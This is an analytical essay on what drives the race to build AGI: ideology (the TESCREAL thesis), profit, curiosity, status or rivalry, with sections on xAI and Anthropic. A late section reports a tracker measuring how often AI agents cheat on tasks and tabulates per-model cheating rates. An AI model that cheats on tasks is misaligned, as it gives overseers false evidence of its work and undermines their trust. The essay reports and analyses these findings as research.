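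Others left in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI forecasting the future of AI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned a month later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which strengthened one of OpenAI's competitors.

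Tallinn co-founded two organisations that study or campaign against extinction risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He told Hsu that individual shareholders had less and less say at Anthropic, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to hold back a powerful model that year.

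Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had proposed an early form of digital money to the cypherpunks in 1998, also had a chance to invest in Anthropic but turned it down. Dai did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in something that seemed to increase the danger, and expected owning shares to bias any later judgement of the company. Tallinn has called this a fair criticism of his own choice to invest, but he still thinks Anthropic's founders would have found the money without him, perhaps on better terms.

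## Ideology compared with money, curiosity and rivalry as explanations

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have made the best-known scholarly case that ideology drives the race to build AGI. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the research institute DAIR after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a former longtermist. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* groups seven movements under the label TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better.

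### The TESCREAL thesis

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres drew on statements by leading figures, press investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven TESCREAL movements share ancestors and members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, and have discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. They also point to the movements' rich supporters, including Musk, Thiel, Altman, Tallinn and Andreessen.

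Gebru and Torres's most contested claim is that the push for AGI belongs to the tradition of eugenics, as a new attempt to create a superior being. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped that genetic engineering could do this within a generation, and they count the TESCREAL movements as part of that wave. Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

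The movement's roots in eugenics are real, but they explain little about why anyone builds AGI today. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and people can use those methods without wanting to breed better humans. There is more direct evidence of prejudice in the movement: in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. That is a good reason to distrust some of these people's ideas about who should benefit from technology, but it doesn't explain why some of them chose to build AI and others, including Bostrom, chose to write about its dangers.

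The paper's strongest argument, which does not depend on eugenics, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. An engineer can test a bridge because somebody has specified what it must carry, but nobody has specified what such a system is for. Gebru and Torres conclude that the goal itself makes the product unsafe, and that researchers should instead build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Drexler, whom the Extropians admired, made a similar recommendation in 2019, proposing many limited AI services. But a company that cared only about sales would also like a product that everyone can use for everything, so the lack of a defined purpose is weak evidence of a utopian motive.

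Gebru and Torres argue that these views drive the AGI race as a whole, not that every AGI researcher holds them. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a guide for general readers, notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these views. A claim about the whole race is more plausible than one about every researcher, but it is also harder to test, because finding a builder who has never heard of the Extropians would not refute it.

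### Safety as part of the same culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how concern for safety spreads. It studies the online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions that hold the AI safety community together. It calls this group an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

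Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer-science student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on reducing the risks. The student then takes a job building large language models and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer. They say many real people have followed a similar path. If so, fear of AI, like hope, can lead people into capability work. But the study has no comparison group, and a talented programmer with no interest in safety might well have taken the same job.

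They also argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims, because governments have begun to act on those claims. There is some evidence that the claims need more checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the method. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. With a sample this small, the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

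In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, is much more suspicious and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In this account, transhumanists found by the late 1990s that their libertarian politics and loud optimism were putting people off. James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised them in 2002 to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman thinks that by raising the risk of extinction themselves, AI's advocates then inoculated the project against stronger criticism and made AGI sound inevitable.

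Gleiberman compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, an imaginary Soviet lead that helped cause an arms race. The comparison fits OpenAI quite well, which its founders started partly because they feared what Google might do. Gleiberman also notes that Open Philanthropy's safety grants went to OpenAI and to a Berkeley centre where the roboticist Pieter Abbeel worked. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, which makes robots that pick goods in warehouses. This shows that safety funding can support researchers who also build commercial products, but not that the funders intended it.

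The Trojan-horse account doesn't easily explain people who take the danger seriously enough to oppose the companies. Nate Soares, now the president of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Gleiberman quotes this as evidence that concern about safety serves the project of building AGI. But in 2025 Soares co-wrote a book calling for a worldwide halt. He may still want AGI one day, but a halt would ruin many of the investments that the talk of safety was supposed to protect.

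### Objections and replies

The writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label helps outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats disagree fiercely but both accept elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space.

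Torres has answered the charge of lumping people together by saying that not everyone who identifies with one of the seven movements is a "TESCREAList", and that some effective altruists do not care about AGI or longtermism. This is a fair reply, but if we can't infer what someone thinks about AGI from their membership in one of the movements, we can't infer much from it about why they build AGI.

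Torres also addresses the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen in a Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces AI's "boosters and doomers" to common origins. Gebru and Torres likewise call the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin. They are right about the common origins, but those origins do not explain why some people build AGI while others try to ban it. Even *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of what AI executives say, notes that longtermism can either support criticism of AI as an existential risk or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

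The charge of guilt by association is strongest against the eugenics claim, since almost any belief has some disreputable ancestors. *Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the same method to the critics by tracing hostility to "progress" back to older ideas, many of them from the political right. One commenter agreed that the thread worked better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll" than as a serious argument, and much the same objection applies to the eugenics claim.

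*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests a more useful way to criticise these movements. It distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. People can similarly agree that justice matters and still argue about what is just. A critic can therefore reject the idea that AGI is humanity's destiny without dismissing everyone who tries to make AI safe.

Critics also say that the ideological account neglects ordinary commerce, which is only partly fair. Gebru and Torres discuss how companies use talk of safety to avoid responsibility for harm they already cause. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors of the *First Monday* special issue in which their paper appeared blamed "power, wealth, and ideology" together. But naming several causes does not show how much each one contributed.

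Some later versions of the thesis are less careful. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" whose billionaire believers want to replace human labour and democracy. Maréchal is happy to drop the acronym, which puts some people off, and lists other names, such as Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation". A better name would make the thesis easier to discuss but would not add evidence for it.

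### What the other explanations predict

Each of the main rivals to ideology predicts something that a belief in utopia would not lead us to expect:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Interest in AGI grows when it attracts customers and investors, and fades when it does not | Little money before 2010, enormous sums after ChatGPT |
| Curiosity | Scientists keep going even if they expect no utopia and fear the result | Geoffrey Hinton in 2015 |
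| Status | People choose the work their colleagues admire, even when the pay is the same | Yudkowsky's reluctance to admit that he wasn't ready |
| Competition between companies | A company hurries or drops precautions because of what its rivals do | Google's reaction to ChatGPT |
| Competition between states | Officials with no interest in the singularity demand speed, and relax if other countries slow down | Vance's speech in Paris, though no country has tested the second half |

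Profit is a good explanation of why so many companies now say they are building AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s, and that it later became "central to their marketing efforts". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such a vague goal appeals to venture capitalists, who need a few of their investments to grow enormously. A company that promises to transform civilisation at some unknown date can keep changing its plans without anyone being able to show that it has failed, whereas a company that promises a better kind of insulin has clearly failed if it doesn't produce it. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks longtermism helps by presenting a risky investment as a duty to future generations.

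Profit is a poor explanation for why the pioneers worked on AGI. In 2002 Goertzel and his co-editor thought "Real AI" too controversial even for a book title, and the Singularity Institute relied on donations. Anyone who mainly wanted money could have found much easier ways to make it. A utopian motive would explain why they chose unpopular, badly paid work, but so would curiosity.

Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of modern AI, is an example of someone driven by curiosity rather than hopes of utopia or immortality. At a meeting in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he carried on, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker. Scientists were also interested in general machine intelligence long before the Extropians existed. The researchers who gave AI its name in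 1955 proposed to study how a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

Curiosity doesn't necessarily favour capability work. Some problems in AI safety, such as how a program can trust a rewritten version of itself, are as interesting to a mathematician as anything in machine learning. But capability work gives quicker feedback. A programmer can see within hours whether a new model performs better, but may never find out whether a safety method would have worked on a superintelligence. So a researcher who likes solving problems may drift towards capability work without any view about the future.

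The desire for status can also draw people towards either building AGI or securing it. In the small AGI circles of 2002 it drew them towards writing code, but it should draw them towards safety in a community that admires safety researchers. Status is therefore a poor explanation for why early enthusiasts leaned towards building, unless somebody can show which work people admired at the time.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the view that a country, usually the United States, should race rival states to AGI. AGI has to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that others can't overcome. That country's victory has to be much better for the world than a rival's. And the rival has to be racing too, or likely to start. None of these assumptions requires any hope of utopia, so an official who expects AGI to bring only better weapons could accept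 them all.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart in public statements. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares essays by Altman and Amodei and finds that both present AGI as the next step in a long history of progress, which makes opposing it seem like opposing history. A believer would write that way, but so would an executive who wanted to convince investors that AGI was certain to arrive. Better evidence comes from what people do when their beliefs and interests conflict.

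### Builders from outside these movements

Meta has fewer ties to the enthusiasts' networks than DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who set up its AI laboratory in 2013 and was its chief AI scientist for years, ridiculed fears of extinction and disliked the term "AGI". Yet in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told The Verge that Meta would try to build general intelligence, because the products he wanted would need it and because many of the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. In 2025 he set up a laboratory for superintelligence and offered some researchers very high pay. Both of his reasons are commercial, but the second also depends on the researchers' curiosity and ambition.

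Meta is an imperfect comparison. Thiel was on its board for 17 years, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, co-founded Facebook. But there is no sign that either persuaded the company to build AGI.

Chinese companies are further removed from the early techno-utopians. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that there was little commercial reason for its basic research and that curiosity drove it. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main goal and promised to spend heavily on computing power. Alibaba sells cloud services, so more powerful AI would bring it more customers.

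These examples show that a company can decide to build AGI without sharing the Extropians' beliefs, but not that the race would have begun without the Extropians. By the time Zuckerberg and Wu made their announcements, DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI a respectable goal and shown that larger models worked, so other companies could copy that goal without the beliefs that first inspired it.

It is very hard to say when the race would have begun without the enthusiasts. Google researchers developed the transformer while working mainly on machine translation, an ordinary commercial problem. Other companies were building steadily larger models before OpenAI released GPT-3, though none came close to its size. So someone would probably have built very capable AI eventually. The enthusiasts probably made it happen sooner, and they may have persuaded companies to aim for a single general system instead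 of many specialised ones.

### Believers who refused to build

Yudkowsky's institute, which now campaigns for a halt, shared the builders' hopes and had more reason than most to continue its original plan. The Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that the "doomer" writings that inspired Altman to found OpenAI also motivate some of the company's fiercest opponents. If the same texts led people to opposite decisions, something other than the texts must explain the difference.

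Techno-utopian writing may have convinced its readers that AGI was possible and enormously important, much as a strict religious upbringing can lead both a priest and a campaigning atheist to care about religion. A shared influence like this doesn't explain why people then disagree. What the readers did next depended on how dangerous they thought AGI was, whether they believed anyone could stop it, and whether they thought their own team would be more careful than the others.

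Brennan makes a similar point about Torres's disagreement with longtermists. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry more about AI than about climate change, and someone who doesn't think so will not, whatever they believe about distant generations. Brennan goes a little too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", since a person's philosophy affects how much worse extinction seems than a disaster that most people survive. But eight billion deaths would be terrible on nearly any view, so it still matters a great deal whether AI might kill everyone that soon.

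Those who refused to build AGI also had less to lose, since Yudkowsky's institute had no product or investors to give up. Whether people built or refused may therefore have depended partly on what they stood to lose when the danger began to look real.

### Musk's vision and xAI's record

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). Musk's memo announcing the deal is one of the most openly utopian documents any AI company has published. He wrote that the combined company would build "a sentient sun" and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). He expected profits from data centres in orbit to pay for bases on the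 Moon and a civilisation on Mars.

The plan resembles that of O'Neill, who also wanted to pay for settlements by collecting solar power in space. It also includes his mass drivers, catapults that would launch AI hardware built in a lunar factory. Ten days after the merger, as co-founders were leaving xAI, Musk invited people to join "if the idea of mass drivers on the Moon appeals to you", SatNews (2026) reports. This is a clear case of Musk using the space movement's hopes to recruit AI researchers.

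The deal also had practical purposes. Mogensen, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, quotes the argument in Musk's memo that data centres on Earth need immense power and cooling, while satellites could use constant sunlight. Mogensen adds that Starship, the rocket needed to launch them, was behind schedule and largely unproven. According to SatNews, the company's more immediate priorities were a payments service called X Money and putting its chatbot, Grok, into the next Starlink satellites. The memo did not mention Grok, which some countries had recently blocked for producing sexualised deepfakes of women.

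SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Maréchal writes that a major part of the pitch in its prospectus was that the industry was on the verge of creating AGI or superintelligence. By September the company was worth more than $2 trillion. A prospectus exists to sell shares, so the claim shows that investors would pay for the vision, but it doesn't show that the people who made it believed it. Musk may well believe it, since he talked about settling Mars long before there was any money in AI. But either belief or profit could explain the claim, so the prospectus is poor evidence for choosing between them.

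### Comparing safety records

Expert grades don't support the idea that utopian visions made companies careless, since the most visionary companies should then have the worst safety records. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and Max Tegmark helped to found, asks experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and public safety commitments. In December 2025 they gave their best grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the closest ties to the early enthusiasts. Meta and three Chinese companies, which have few such ties, got about the same low grades as xAI.

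This counts against the simple form of the steering claim, but the ranking is slanted. The institute came out of the same networks as the top three companies, and its index gives credit for things those networks care about, such as published plans for controlling very advanced AI. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic. A panel that gave more weight to copyright or working conditions might have ranked the companies differently.

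How the AIs behave is a more direct test than what companies publish. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table sets some of its results beside the earlier company grades:

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated | Company's grade in December 2025 |
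|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C+ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | D |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | C |

Google's two models are 54.8 percentage points apart, which is more than the gap between Grok and the best model in the table, even though the same leaders with the same hopes for AGI oversaw both. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, so differences in size, training or the effort spent on each model are more likely causes than ideology. Grok's result fits the idea that xAI cared more about space than about how its product behaved, but if those other differences can produce such a large gap within one company, they could also account for much of the gap between companies.

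Cheating on a task is also only one kind of unsafe behaviour. A model that never cheats could still help someone design a weapon, and a weak model may do little harm even if it cheats often. Five models are too few to show a general relationship between a company's vision and its safety record, particularly since all four companies say they want to build extremely capable AI.

### The statement against Anthropic

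Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that fear of AI makes a company safe. On 18 November 2026, shortly before it listed its shares, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called it "not a safe AI company". In 2023 Amodei had signed the centre's one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories of the new statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February 2026 the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

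Anthropic argues that careful companies should be among those building the most advanced AI, because others will build it even if one company pauses. It also maintains that its current models are reasonably safe, and that month it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. METR had reviewed a similar claim about Anthropic's earlier models in October. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it thought the company's evidence was far from enough to rule out misaligned goals with confidence.

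The signatories objected for very different reasons. An accelerationist may dislike Anthropic's support for regulation, while a safety researcher may think the company is moving too fast. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what is wrong with Anthropic's beliefs. But readers can check the charge about racing against what the company did. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mainly on what it expected from future models, and it kept building them.

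In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and it later withdrew the promise. Competition explains the withdrawal better than utopian hope does. The founders already hoped for cured diseases and longer lives when they made the promise, and there is no sign that they hoped for more when they withdrew it. By then, however, they had stronger rivals, far more customers and a share sale to prepare for.
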